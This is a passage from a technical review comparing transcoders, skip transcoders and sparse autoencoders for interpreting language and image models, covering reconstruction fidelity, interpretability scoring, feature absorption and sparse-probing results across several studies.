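The improvement in reconstruction therefore comes from the skip path. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the study, summarize its result as showing that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this. McDougall and colleagues independently confirmed the effect of the skip path on Gemma 3. In their plot of FVU against L0, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders both had lower error with skip paths than without them. The plot compares only transcoders, so it does not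 show whether a skip transcoder beats an SAE.

Paulo and Belrose also compared a skip transcoder with a residual-stream SAE on Pythia-160M. Replacing the sixth MLP layer with a skip transcoder (k = 32) raised the loss to about that of a checkpoint saved after a quarter of the training data. Using the SAE at the same layer raised it to about that of a checkpoint saved after a tenth of the data. This scale is rough because the loss does not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next. The SAE's task was also harder, because it replaced the whole residual stream.

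### What the skip path carries

If the linear path accounts for the win, the natural next step is to find out what is in it. Paulo and colleagues suggested singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

W_skip = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in the decomposition measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies this by a strength s, and writes the result along an output direction u. For Pythia-160M, there are up to 768 terms. They have no threshold, so nearly all of them contribute on every token, whereas only 32 latents do at k = 32. The decomposition would help a reader if a few strengths were much larger than the rest and their directions had recognisable meanings. Otherwise the reader has to interpret up to 768 dense components as well as the latents.

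*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas that use an MLP layer's weights to find its best linear or quadratic approximation without training, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. In small image classifiers, the approximations explained so much of the variance that adversarial images designed against them also fooled the original network. For a skip transcoder, the linear formula would give a baseline with no latents, and comparing its FVU with the full skip transcoder's would show how much the latents add.

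Real activations are not Gaussian, and *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* recommends fine-tuning the polynomial on real samples where the Gaussian assumption is too strict. The computation also grows steeply with the polynomial's degree. For a Pythia-160M layer with 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, the linear calculation involves about 2.4 million numbers and the quadratic one about 1.8 billion. A trained W_skip need not match the linear formula, because the latents are trained alongside it and can take over part of the linear computation.

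### The interpretability scores

Paulo and colleagues scored samples of 500 latents by fuzzing and detection, using Llama 3.1 70B both to write the explanations and to apply them. Transcoder latents scored higher than SAE latents on average. Each sample had ten times as many latents as the 50 of each kind that Dunefsky and colleagues rated by hand. If the scores of individual latents vary by 10 to 15 percentage points around their mean, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of one to two points, so the random choice of latents is unlikely to explain a gap of several points. This margin does not include differences between training runs, which could be larger.

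The transcoders' higher interpretability scores could come from their training target or from their encoder's input. The scores depend only on the encoder, and the SAE's encoder reads only the MLP's output, which may be harder to describe in words than the full residual stream that the transcoder's encoder reads. When Dunefsky and colleagues gave the SAE the same input as the transcoder, they rated the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable. This suggests that much of the transcoders' advantage comes from the encoder's input, but the evidence is weak because the studies used different models and raters. Scoring an SAE trained on the MLP input with the same pipeline would settle the question.

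The evidence that the skip path does not harm interpretability is narrower. Paulo and colleagues had a plain transcoder for comparison only on Pythia-160M, and their interpretability scores do not cover the skip path itself.

In a stricter test of the explanations, Paulo and Belrose replaced the encoder of their Pythia-160M transcoder with Llama 3 8B. For each latent, Llama read the written explanation and a passage of text, then rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the latent should be active on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to match the spread of the latent's real activations, kept the 32 largest and passed them to the decoder. Pythia then predicted text about as badly as it did with the MLP layer's output set to zero. The residual-stream SAE gave similar results.

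The main reason is that only 32 of the transcoder's 32,768 latents are active on any token. If the explanations let Llama correctly classify 99% of inactive latents, the remaining 1% would still produce more than 300 false activations, ten times the number of real ones. The measured figure was around 80%, which means more than 6,000 false activations before rescaling. Fuzzing and detection do not expose this problem because half of their test passages are real examples, while an average latent in this dictionary is active on about one token in a thousand. A higher score on these balanced tests means that a latent has a better label, but not that the label could replace the latent.

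### Weighting latents by how often they are active

An average interpretability score also depends on how the latents are weighted. A plain average counts every latent equally, however rarely it is active, while a frequency-weighted average counts each in proportion to how often it is active, and so describes a typical activation.

Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents and k = 32. Ten of the latents are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.5, while the others all score 0.9. The ten make up only 0.03% of the dictionary, so the plain average is still 0.90. But they account for 5 of the 32 activations on a typical token, so the average weighted by activation frequency is 0.84. A random sample of 500 latents would miss all ten about six times out of seven.

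Quirke and colleagues noticed that many latents make sense only at high activations. One skip transcoder latent, for example, was active on documentation text in Python code in the top 70% of its activation range and on unrelated text below that. They tried to remove the weak activations by training binary dictionaries, in which every latent is either 0 or 1, alongside ordinary ones on two small open models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. They scored 100 latents from each dictionary in each of four layers.

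On SmolLM2-135M, the binary skip transcoders had an unweighted average fuzzing score at least as high as that of the ordinary ones in every layer and at every k. With frequency weighting, the binary versions often scored lower. In layer 9, the most frequently active binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no latent in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these very frequently active latents. The binary versions also raised the model's loss more, and Quirke and colleagues do not recommend them for most purposes.

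The results were different for the larger model. The scores are F1 scores, which reflect both how many real activations the judge finds and how many false ones it reports.

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

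The binary skip transcoder stayed ahead under both the unweighted and weighted averages, but weighting shrank its detection lead from 0.17 to 0.03. These numbers come from a single training run. On a test with equal numbers of real and false examples, a judge that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67, so several of the ordinary transcoder's scores are not impressive.

The same choice of average could affect the comparison between SAEs and transcoders. With the same k and number of latents, both dictionaries have the same average activation rate, but they can spread the activations differently. If more of the SAE's latents are dead (never active), the others have to activate more often, and latents that activate more often tend to score a little lower. Reporting both averages would show how much of the gap depends on this choice.

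High scores can also overstate how well an explanation fits. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary latent with perfect scores, whose explanation was the verb "search" and its variants. They found that the latent was inactive on some instances of the word, even in passages where it was active on others. The test missed these because its negative examples were random passages, few of which involved searching. They also sorted the latents of one binary transcoder into groups by fuzzing score, with each group active about equally often, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly every group had the same effect on the model's loss, except for two near the top, which had a larger effect. Over most of the range, then, a latent's fuzzing score was unrelated to how much the model depended on it.

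### Feature absorption

Paulo and colleagues also tested for feature absorption, a fault that sparsity encourages in dictionaries when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with separate "pig" and "mammal" latents would normally activate both on the word "pig". But if the "pig" latent also writes the mammal direction, the "mammal" latent can stay off for pigs. This lowers L0 and reconstructs the input equally well, but anyone who uses the "mammal" latent to detect mammals will unexpectedly miss pigs.

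*SAEBench* measures this with the first letters of words. A latent for "starts with S" might activate on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%, where latents for particular words represent the first letter instead. The test counts tokens on which the main latents for a letter fall short and other latents make up the difference, including partial cases.

Training for sparsity encourages absorption in transcoders, as it does in SAEs. If the MLP layer writes something for every mammal, the "pig" latent can include it in its own decoder direction, so the "mammal" latent doesn't need to activate. In principle, the skip path might help, because a general concept that the layer passes on linearly would not need a latent. Paulo and colleagues found similar amounts of absorption in transcoders and SAEs. Their measurements were noisy and could have missed a modest difference in either direction,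 but there is no sign that changing the training target solves the problem.

### Adding the identity matrix

Most published SAEs that researchers use for detecting or removing concepts work on the residual stream, while the SAEs in the study work on MLP outputs. The residual stream transcoder that Paulo and colleagues proposed, with the identity matrix added to W_skip, was meant to bridge the gap:

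x_next ≈ (I + W_skip) x + W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Because x still bypasses the latents, the converted network is poorly suited to tests that remove a concept by switching latents off. Paulo and colleagues therefore left out the benchmark's unlearning and concept-removal tests.

In one removal test, a classifier that should recognise a person's profession has also learned to rely on gender. The tester sets a few gender latents to zero and checks whether the classifier does better on profession alone. Another test does this for several classes and checks that removing one leaves the others intact. *SAEBench* uses zeroing because it removes a concept only if the chosen latents hold all of it.

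For example, the stream entering the layer might have a component of 6 along the gender direction, and the layer might add 1, with 0.4 from the skip path and 0.6 from the latents. A good residual-stream SAE represents the full 7 in its latents, so zeroing them brings the component to 0. Zeroing the converted skip transcoder's latents lowers it only to 6.4, which barely affects the classifier.

An SAE on the MLP output has nearly the same limitation. Zeroing its latents removes the 1 that the layer added and leaves 6, so the skip path accounts only for the difference between 6 and 6.4. The limitation therefore counts against replacing residual-stream SAEs with transcoders, but hardly at all against replacing the MLP-output SAEs that Paulo and colleagues tested.

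The reason is also weaker for the unlearning test, which uses a different intervention. The tester picks latents that are active far more often on hazardous biology text than on ordinary text, and sets them to negative values whenever they become active. The model should then fail questions on the hazardous material and still answer general ones. A latent with a negative value writes against its own direction, which can cancel content that came through the identity matrix. A transcoder could be tested this way, but a good result would show that its latents are useful for pushing the model away from a topic, not that they contain the topic.

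The advice to switch is therefore sound mainly for someone who wants to label what a single MLP layer does, would otherwise train an SAE on its output, and can accept an unlabeled linear term. The study does not compare transcoders' interpretability scores with those of residual-stream SAEs, and the conversion does not produce a substitute for those SAEs. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for Gemma 3 later that year. For every layer, they trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders with and without the skip path.

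## Reconstruction at equal sparsity on Gemma and on an image generator

Dunefsky and colleagues found that plain transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs at the same L0, while Paulo and colleagues found that they did worse on Pythia-160M. GPT-2 and Pythia models have ordinary MLP layers, whereas most recent language models have gated ones. Later studies repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma models and on an image generator, using other training methods, and their results are also mixed.

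### Plain transcoders fall behind on Gemma 2

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total, and one set of plain transcoders for the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. They measured how much the transcoders and MLP-output SAEs each raised the model's loss over a range of L0. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the loss more at layers throughout the model. They plot this gap as curves but do not give a number for it.

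This reverses the result on GPT-2 small, and Lieberum and colleagues offer several possible reasons without testing them. Transcoders may cope less well than SAEs with larger models or newer designs, such as Gemma 2's gated MLP layers. There is a simple mechanism that could make gated layers harder. A transcoder latent takes a weighted sum of its input and cuts off low values. A ReLU neuron does the same, so one latent can copy one ReLU neuron exactly. No single latent can copy a gated neuron, which multiplies two functions of the input. Suppose both functions equal t on some inputs, so that the neuron's output is y = t²:

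| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

An SAE reads y itself, so the single latent max(0, y) reproduces the output for every t. A plain transcoder reads t and can only join straight lines together. It needs two latents to fit these four values exactly, and it needs more as t ranges over more values. A skip path brings the number back to one for these four inputs:

y = 3t − 2 + 4·max(0, t − 2.5)

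Gating cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain transcoder also lagged on Pythia-160M, a small model with ordinary MLP layers. Another complication is that Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output by the output's root mean square before adding it to the residual stream, and the SAEs read the output after this step. If the transcoders' target lies at the same point, they have to reproduce the rescaling as well as the layer's computation.

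The other reasons concern training. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. The code for either Gemma Scope's transcoders or Dunefsky and colleagues' SAEs may contain a mistake. Lieberum and colleagues also note that Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and no method, such as resampling, to revive dead latents, which are latents that have stopped activating. An SAE with many dead latents is in effect a smaller SAE, so the GPT-2 comparison may have been between transcoders and weak SAEs.

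Gemma Scope's training recipe probably favors SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders like their MLP-output SAEs, except that they did not initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder or subtract the decoder bias from the input, since a transcoder's input and output lie in different spaces. They kept the same learning rate and the same bandwidth, which controls how JumpReLU's thresholds learn and which they had chosen by sweeps over several SAE sites. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned for transcoders instead, and in both studies the kind of dictionary the researchers had tuned for performed better.

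Paulo and colleagues, who also worked on Gemma 2 2B, recommended transcoders over SAEs. Both studies used nominally the same baseline, an SAE on the MLP output, but Paulo and colleagues gave their transcoder a skip path and used TopK for both networks. The skip path is more likely than the use of TopK to explain the different conclusions, because it also accounted for the difference on Pythia-160M. Testing this would require training a JumpReLU skip transcoder on Gemma 2 2B and comparing it with Gemma Scope's SAEs.

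### The skip path across the Gemma 3 models

The team's next release comes close to supplying that experiment. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without a skip path at every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model they trained a finer grid, with 16,000, 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10, 50 or 150. The MLP-output SAEs cover the same widths and targets, so the finer grid allows up to 180 matched comparisons of an SAE, a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder across the five models.

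Their sparsity penalty also makes matching easier. The original Gemma Scope charged a fixed price per active latent, so researchers had to train several dictionaries and see which L0 each one reached. McDougall and colleagues instead set a target L* and penalise the squared distance from it:

penalty = λ · (2 / L*) · (L0 − L*)²

With a target L0 of 50, the penalty is 4λ for a dictionary that uses 60 latents and zero for one that uses 50. An SAE and a transcoder with the same target should therefore end up at nearly the same L0.

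However, the evaluation section gives loss increases for the SAEs but only FVU for the transcoders, and does not compare them directly. The reported gain from the skip path therefore does not show whether a skip transcoder would close the gap that Lieberum and colleagues found.

McDougall and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra parameters, though W_skip adds relatively few in most of the release. For a residual stream of d dimensions and a dictionary of M latents, it increases the number of encoder and decoder weights by a fraction d / (2M). Gemma 3 4B has d = 2,560, so the increase is about 8% for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.5% for one of 262,144. If extra capacity were the main cause of the gain, the gain should shrink in the wide dictionaries.

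Their other reason is that an MLP layer carries some content forward linearly, which they link to cross-layer superposition, the idea that a model may spread one concept over several layers. On one prompt to the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that attribution graphs from skip transcoders needed fewer latents to cover a given share of the total influence on the output. Some reduction is expected, because anything that travels along the linear path needs no latent, and one prompt is weak evidence of how large the reduction usually is.

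Lower FVU may also matter less than it seems. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers with their pruned neurons, adding further terms to the reconstruction closed some of the FVU gap to transcoders but did not lower the KL divergence. Those terms were not a transcoder's skip path, so the result does not carry over directly to skip transcoders, but it means that a loss or KL figure for the Gemma 3 transcoders would be more useful than another FVU curve.

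These comparisons may have to come from outside Google DeepMind, where the team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited by new SAE architectures than they used to be, and would rather see work on large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange model behaviour. The team recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding and steering behavioural traits, and skip transcoders for attribution graphs.

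### Identical recipes on an image generator

*DifFRACT* makes the best-controlled comparison of the two training targets, using FLUX.1 schnell, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs. The model turns random noise into a picture in four passes through the network, guided by a text prompt. In its first 19 blocks, the image and the text have separate residual streams, each with its own MLP layer. The remaining 38 blocks process them together.

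The researchers chose an early, a middle and a late block from the first 19. Each block has two streams, which gives six settings. In each setting they trained three transcoders and three SAEs at different sparsity levels. All 36 dictionaries used ReLU latents with an L1 penalty, the same architecture and the same training setup, and none had a skip path. The two types differed only in that the SAEs reconstructed the layer's output from the output itself, while the transcoders predicted it from the layer's input. In all six settings, the transcoders matched the SAEs or did modestly better at the same L0.

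Dictionary size, activation function and data therefore cannot explain any difference between the two. But the comparison is limited, because each curve rests on three dictionaries and the measure is error as a share of the target's variance (the same quantity as FVU), not the effect on the finished image. The researchers also used the same training setup as for the transcoders in the rest of their work, and it may not suit transcoders and SAEs equally. However, they started every encoder as a transposed copy of its decoder, which should favour SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues had avoided this step for transcoders.

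The three text-stream settings are weaker evidence than the three image-stream ones. FLUX.1 schnell pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so the dictionaries learned mostly from padding activations in the text stream, which may partly explain why text-stream errors are so low. For the transcoders that the researchers trained on the first 16 blocks, FVU was between 0.001 and 0.011 in the text stream and between 0.04 and 0.30 in the image stream. The researchers' own explanation is that the text MLP layers mostly carry the prompt's content through, while the image layers do most of the mixing of text and image. With errors this small, two dictionaries can look equal on text even if neither has been tested hard.

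One detail of the recipe mattered much more than the choice between SAE and transcoder. Activations in FLUX change a lot from one pass to the next, so the researchers let the dictionary adjust its input according to the pass number t:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The vectors scale(t) and shift(t) are learned, and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. Retraining the transcoders of two blocks without this adjustment made hardly any difference in the image stream. In the text stream, the transcoder at block 6 had about twice the error without the adjustment (0.0174 against 0.0088 at the default penalty), with slightly more active latents. At block 12, the transcoder without the adjustment needed 109 active latents per token instead of 23 to reach the same error.

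This one design decision produces a larger gap than the "modest" advantages elsewhere, so a setting that happens to suit one kind of dictionary could easily matter more than the difference between predicting a layer and compressing its output. Like the skip path, the adjustment also contributes to the reconstruction outside the latents, although within a single pass it only changes the encoder's weights and bias.

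### All 32 MLP layers at once

Each of the first 16 blocks has one transcoder for each of its two streams, 32 in total. The researchers inserted all 32 into the model at once, left everything else unchanged, and generated images for 512 prompts. This let errors build up over 16 blocks and four passes.

The results had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's, measured on the compressed form that FLUX produces before it decodes an image into pixels. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two point in the same direction. If the two compressed images have the same length, the squared distance between them is about 43% of the squared length of either. The pictures still kept their overall composition, placement of objects and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

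Image generation magnifies small changes, which accounts for some of this. In another test, the researchers added back each transcoder's exact error for the prompt, leaving only rounding differences. The final similarity was 0.985 when they did this in the first of the four passes, because the later passes enlarged the differences, and 1.000 when they did it in the last. The remaining drop to 0.784 comes from what the transcoders fail to reconstruct, compounded over the whole run.

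The researchers judged the transcoders faithful enough for tracing circuits. That seems fair for the broad layout of a picture and less so for its details. Faithfulness also depends on the stream. In their pruned attribution graphs, error terms supplied on average 30% of the input to the image-stream latents they studied, but only 3.5% for text-stream latents. These terms also include sources that the search found but did not follow further, so reconstruction error alone accounts for somewhat less. The researchers trained SAEs at only three blocks and ran no corresponding replacement test for them. The test therefore measures the combined degradation from 32 transcoders, but doesn't show whether SAEs would have caused less.

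### When predicting the layer costs accuracy

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE because, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains, its input does not include the vector it has to reproduce. It has to learn both which input patterns activate each part of the output and what each part writes. In two of the four comparisons of plain transcoders with MLP-output SAEs, the transcoder reconstructed no worse, although one would expect it to be somewhat worse, all else being equal.

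| Model | Sparsity method | Measure | Plain transcoder compared with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | L1 | loss | level or better |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | loss increase | worse |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | loss increase | worse |
| FLUX.1 schnell | L1 | FVU | level or modestly better |

The results split by sparsity method. An L1 penalty shrinks activations, which adds an error to both networks regardless of their target. That error may be large enough to hide the transcoder's disadvantage, which appears with TopK and JumpReLU. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' suggestion that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders. But the two L1 studies were also the only ones whose training settings came from transcoders, so these four comparisons cannot show whether the sparsity method or the settings explain the split.

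The L1 results matter less to someone choosing a dictionary today, since the main public releases use JumpReLU or TopK. With those methods, a plain transcoder will probably reconstruct an MLP layer somewhat worse than an SAE on the layer's output at the same L0. A skip path recovers at least part of the loss, and on Pythia-160M it recovered all of it, but it adds a linear term that no latent describes. Replacing many layers at once reduces fidelity either way. On FLUX, transcoders that matched SAEs one layer at a time still changed the fine detail of nearly every picture when all 32 ran together.

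## Finding concepts with sparse probes

A transcoder that reconstructs its layer slightly worse than an SAE could still be better for finding a concept. For example, checking whether a model represents that a text is in French takes only one or a few latents that track French. Researchers test whether a dictionary has such latents by training sparse probes, which are small classifiers that use the activations of only a few latents.

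### Building and scoring a probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task they ran Google's Gemma 2 9B on up to 1,024 labelled texts and kept the activation vector at the last token, where the model has already processed the whole text. An SAE's encoder turned each vector into one number per latent. They then gave every latent a score:

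score of latent i = |mean activation on positive texts − mean activation on negative texts|

They kept the k latents with the highest scores and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each latent's activation by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. They then tested the probe on texts they had not used for training. With k = 1, the probe tests whether any single latent tracks the concept. A larger k allows for concepts spread over several latents.

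Their measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose there are four positive and four negative texts and two latents to choose from:

| Latent | Activations on positive texts | Activations on negative texts | Difference of means | AUC |
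|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.75 | 0.84 |
| B | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

There are 16 pairs of a positive and a negative text. Latent A ranks 12 of them correctly and ties on three, so its AUC is 13.5/16. Latent B ranks four correctly and ties on the other 12, so its AUC is 10/16. But B has the larger difference of means, so a probe with k = 1 uses B. Logistic regression can't make up for this choice, because with a single latent it can only rescale the activation or flip its sign. A low score can therefore mean either that the dictionary has no latent for the concept or that the selection step missed a good one.

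*SAEBench* selects latents the same way, but it pools their activations over all the tokens of a text instead of using only the last token. Its standard version has five datasets and reports accuracy, the share of texts the probe classifies correctly.

### Why a transcoder might miss a concept

A probe can only use information that the latents retain. A residual-stream SAE is trained to reconstruct the stream, so if the stream has a large "French" component, a latent for French lowers the SAE's error. A transcoder is trained only to predict the MLP layer's output, so a French latent doesn't lower its error if the layer treats French and English texts alike. A skip path could make this worse, because the layer might only pass the French component along linearly, and W_skip can do that without any latent.

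Paulo and colleagues make a similar argument and call it surprising that their transcoders could compete with SAEs at compressing the residual stream. However, their SAEs were trained on the MLP output, so they don't compress the residual stream either. If the MLP ignores the language of a text, its output has no French component for the SAE to represent, while the transcoder's encoder at least receives one in its input. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect transcoders to probe worse than residual-stream SAEs, but no clear reason to expect them to probe worse than these SAEs.

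### Transcoders and SAEs on the same probing test

An appendix to their study appears to contain the only published direct comparison of SAEs and transcoders on sparse probing. Later studies have compared SAEs with ordinary probes, or transcoders with neurons. The scores below are percentages from *SAEBench* at 16 layers of three models.

| Model | Layer | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Skip transcoder minus SAE |
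|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 69.3 | −2.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | +6.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.4 | +1.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 | +4.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 8 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 71.6 | +3.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 73.7 | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 69.9 | – | 69.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 69.5 | – | 72.4 | +2.9 |
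| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 70.9 | – | 74.5 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 68.7 | – | 69.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 72.2 | – | 69.9 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 74.9 | – | 73.6 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 71.1 | – | 75.3 | +4.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 71.5 | – | 70.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 80.0 | – | 76.0 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 78.9 | – | 75.2 | −3.7 |

Paulo and colleagues report similar performance, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. That summary fits Pythia-160M, where the skip transcoder leads at every layer from 2 onwards. On Llama 3.2 1B, each method leads at some layers. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, the SAE leads at all three layers, most clearly at the two later ones. Across the three models, the skip transcoder leads at nine of the 16 layers.

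Many of these gaps are too small to trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same tests five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed. On the five-dataset probe with k = 1, two scores must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable. Paulo and colleagues do not state their k, but their scores look like k = 1, since Chanin's SAE on Gemma 2 2B averaged 72% with one latent and 85% with five. By Chanin's threshold, seven of the 16 gaps are reliable, five in favour of the skip transcoder and two in favour of the SAE. This count is generous, because the threshold covers only the randomness of the test, and retraining a dictionary would also change its score. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, every seed produced a different winner on this test.

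The SAE scores 67.1% on average over the six layers of Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder 68.1% and the skip transcoder 70.0%. The dictionary doesn't seem to have lost any useful latents there because of the skip path.

On Gemma at layer 18, the SAE explained only 20.9% of the variance in the layer's output, while the skip transcoder explained 81.7%. The SAE raised the model's loss by 2.1% and the skip transcoder by 0.5%. Yet the SAE was 3.7 points better at probing. An SAE that explains so little variance has probably trained badly, so this result is weak evidence of how good SAEs can be. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more faithful dictionary is better for finding concepts.

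*SAEBench* likewise found that, among SAEs, gains on proxy scores such as reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably carry over to practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstructed slightly worse than several other designs but did better at probing and at separating concepts. The original ReLU design reconstructed worst, but its widest, least sparse version scored best when the probe could use only one latent. *SAEBench* also warns that probing scores fall in a narrow range across designs, so a difference of a few points is not a good reason to choose one dictionary over another.

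Chanin's audit also makes it less important that Paulo and colleagues skipped the benchmark's two concept-removal tests. He found that when a tester zeroes many latents, scores on both tests get worse the longer an SAE trains, and he advises against using either test.

### Ordinary probes as the standard

In *SAEBench*, every SAE beat a probe on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which reached 65% on Gemma 2 2B. That probe is a weak baseline, since a practitioner with labelled texts would use all the coordinates together. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses among five such methods, including logistic regression on the whole activation vector, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and reports its AUC on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the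 options and checked whether the test AUC improved. This avoids reporting whichever of many SAE probes happened to do best on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this and thought a dictionary of ready-made concepts would help more when the data were poor. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. For the flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because corrupted validation data cannot be used to choose a method. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

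They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered texts, such as translations. On these texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the original test and 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The latent was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one, so it had learned something closer to an English phrase than to the general concept suggested by its label, "mentions of living rooms".

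Weak baselines were one problem with earlier claims for SAE probes. Letting SAE probes use each latent's highest activation over the whole text raised the share of tasks on which they beat ordinary last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a learned way of combining tokens too. They also compared eight SAE designs from the previous two years and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

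None of these experiments included a transcoder. But if transcoders work about as well as SAEs for probing, as SAEBench scores suggest, they probably would not beat logistic regression either. A dictionary is still useful to someone who doesn't yet know which concept to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples of the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one latent pointed to mislabelled sentences in a standard grammar dataset, although they then found that logistic regression could identify the errors too.

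### Neurons against transcoders on 113 tasks

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same 113 tasks on transcoders and on the MLP layer's own neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They did not include SAEs. They mention eight transcoders in the text, but their full results contain nine because Llama 3.1 8B has two of different sizes.

| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
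|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32,000 latents) | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (131,000 latents) | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.890 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.886 | 0.859 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 2 2B (skip) | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
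| Llama 3.2 1B (skip) | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 |

The neurons have the higher average AUC in every row. The gap is 0.028 to 0.070 with one unit and 0.012 to 0.031 with 16 units. Counting only differences above 0.005, the neurons did better on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks and the transcoders on 6 to 18. Two of the nine transcoders are skip transcoders. The one for Gemma 2 2B has the largest gap, but the one for Llama 3.2 1B has an ordinary gap, so there is no clear sign that the skip path widens the gap.

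These averages are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the layer with the best test AUC for each task. Suppose a probe's true AUC is 0.80 at each of 32 layers, and chance moves each measurement by about 0.02, which is realistic for a test set of a few hundred texts. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest measured AUC will be about 0.84. In practice the inflation is smaller, because every layer is tested on the same texts and so the errors are partly shared. It affects both neurons and transcoders, but not necessarily equally, because it grows with how much a method's scores vary between layers.

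Shabalin and Piotrowski give a second set of scores for k = 1, using one transcoder per model, but don't state how they chose the layer. In these scores, the neurons' lead is 0.011 instead of 0.040 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.022 instead of 0.028 on Gemma 3 4B. On the other six models, the gap changes by 0.006 or less. The neurons' lead is therefore probably real, but its size on Llama 3.1 8B is uncertain.

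AUC itself may also favour neurons. A transcoder latent is inactive on most texts, so many pairs of a positive and a negative text are ties. If a latent is active on a share p of the positive texts and on no negative ones, then

AUC = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

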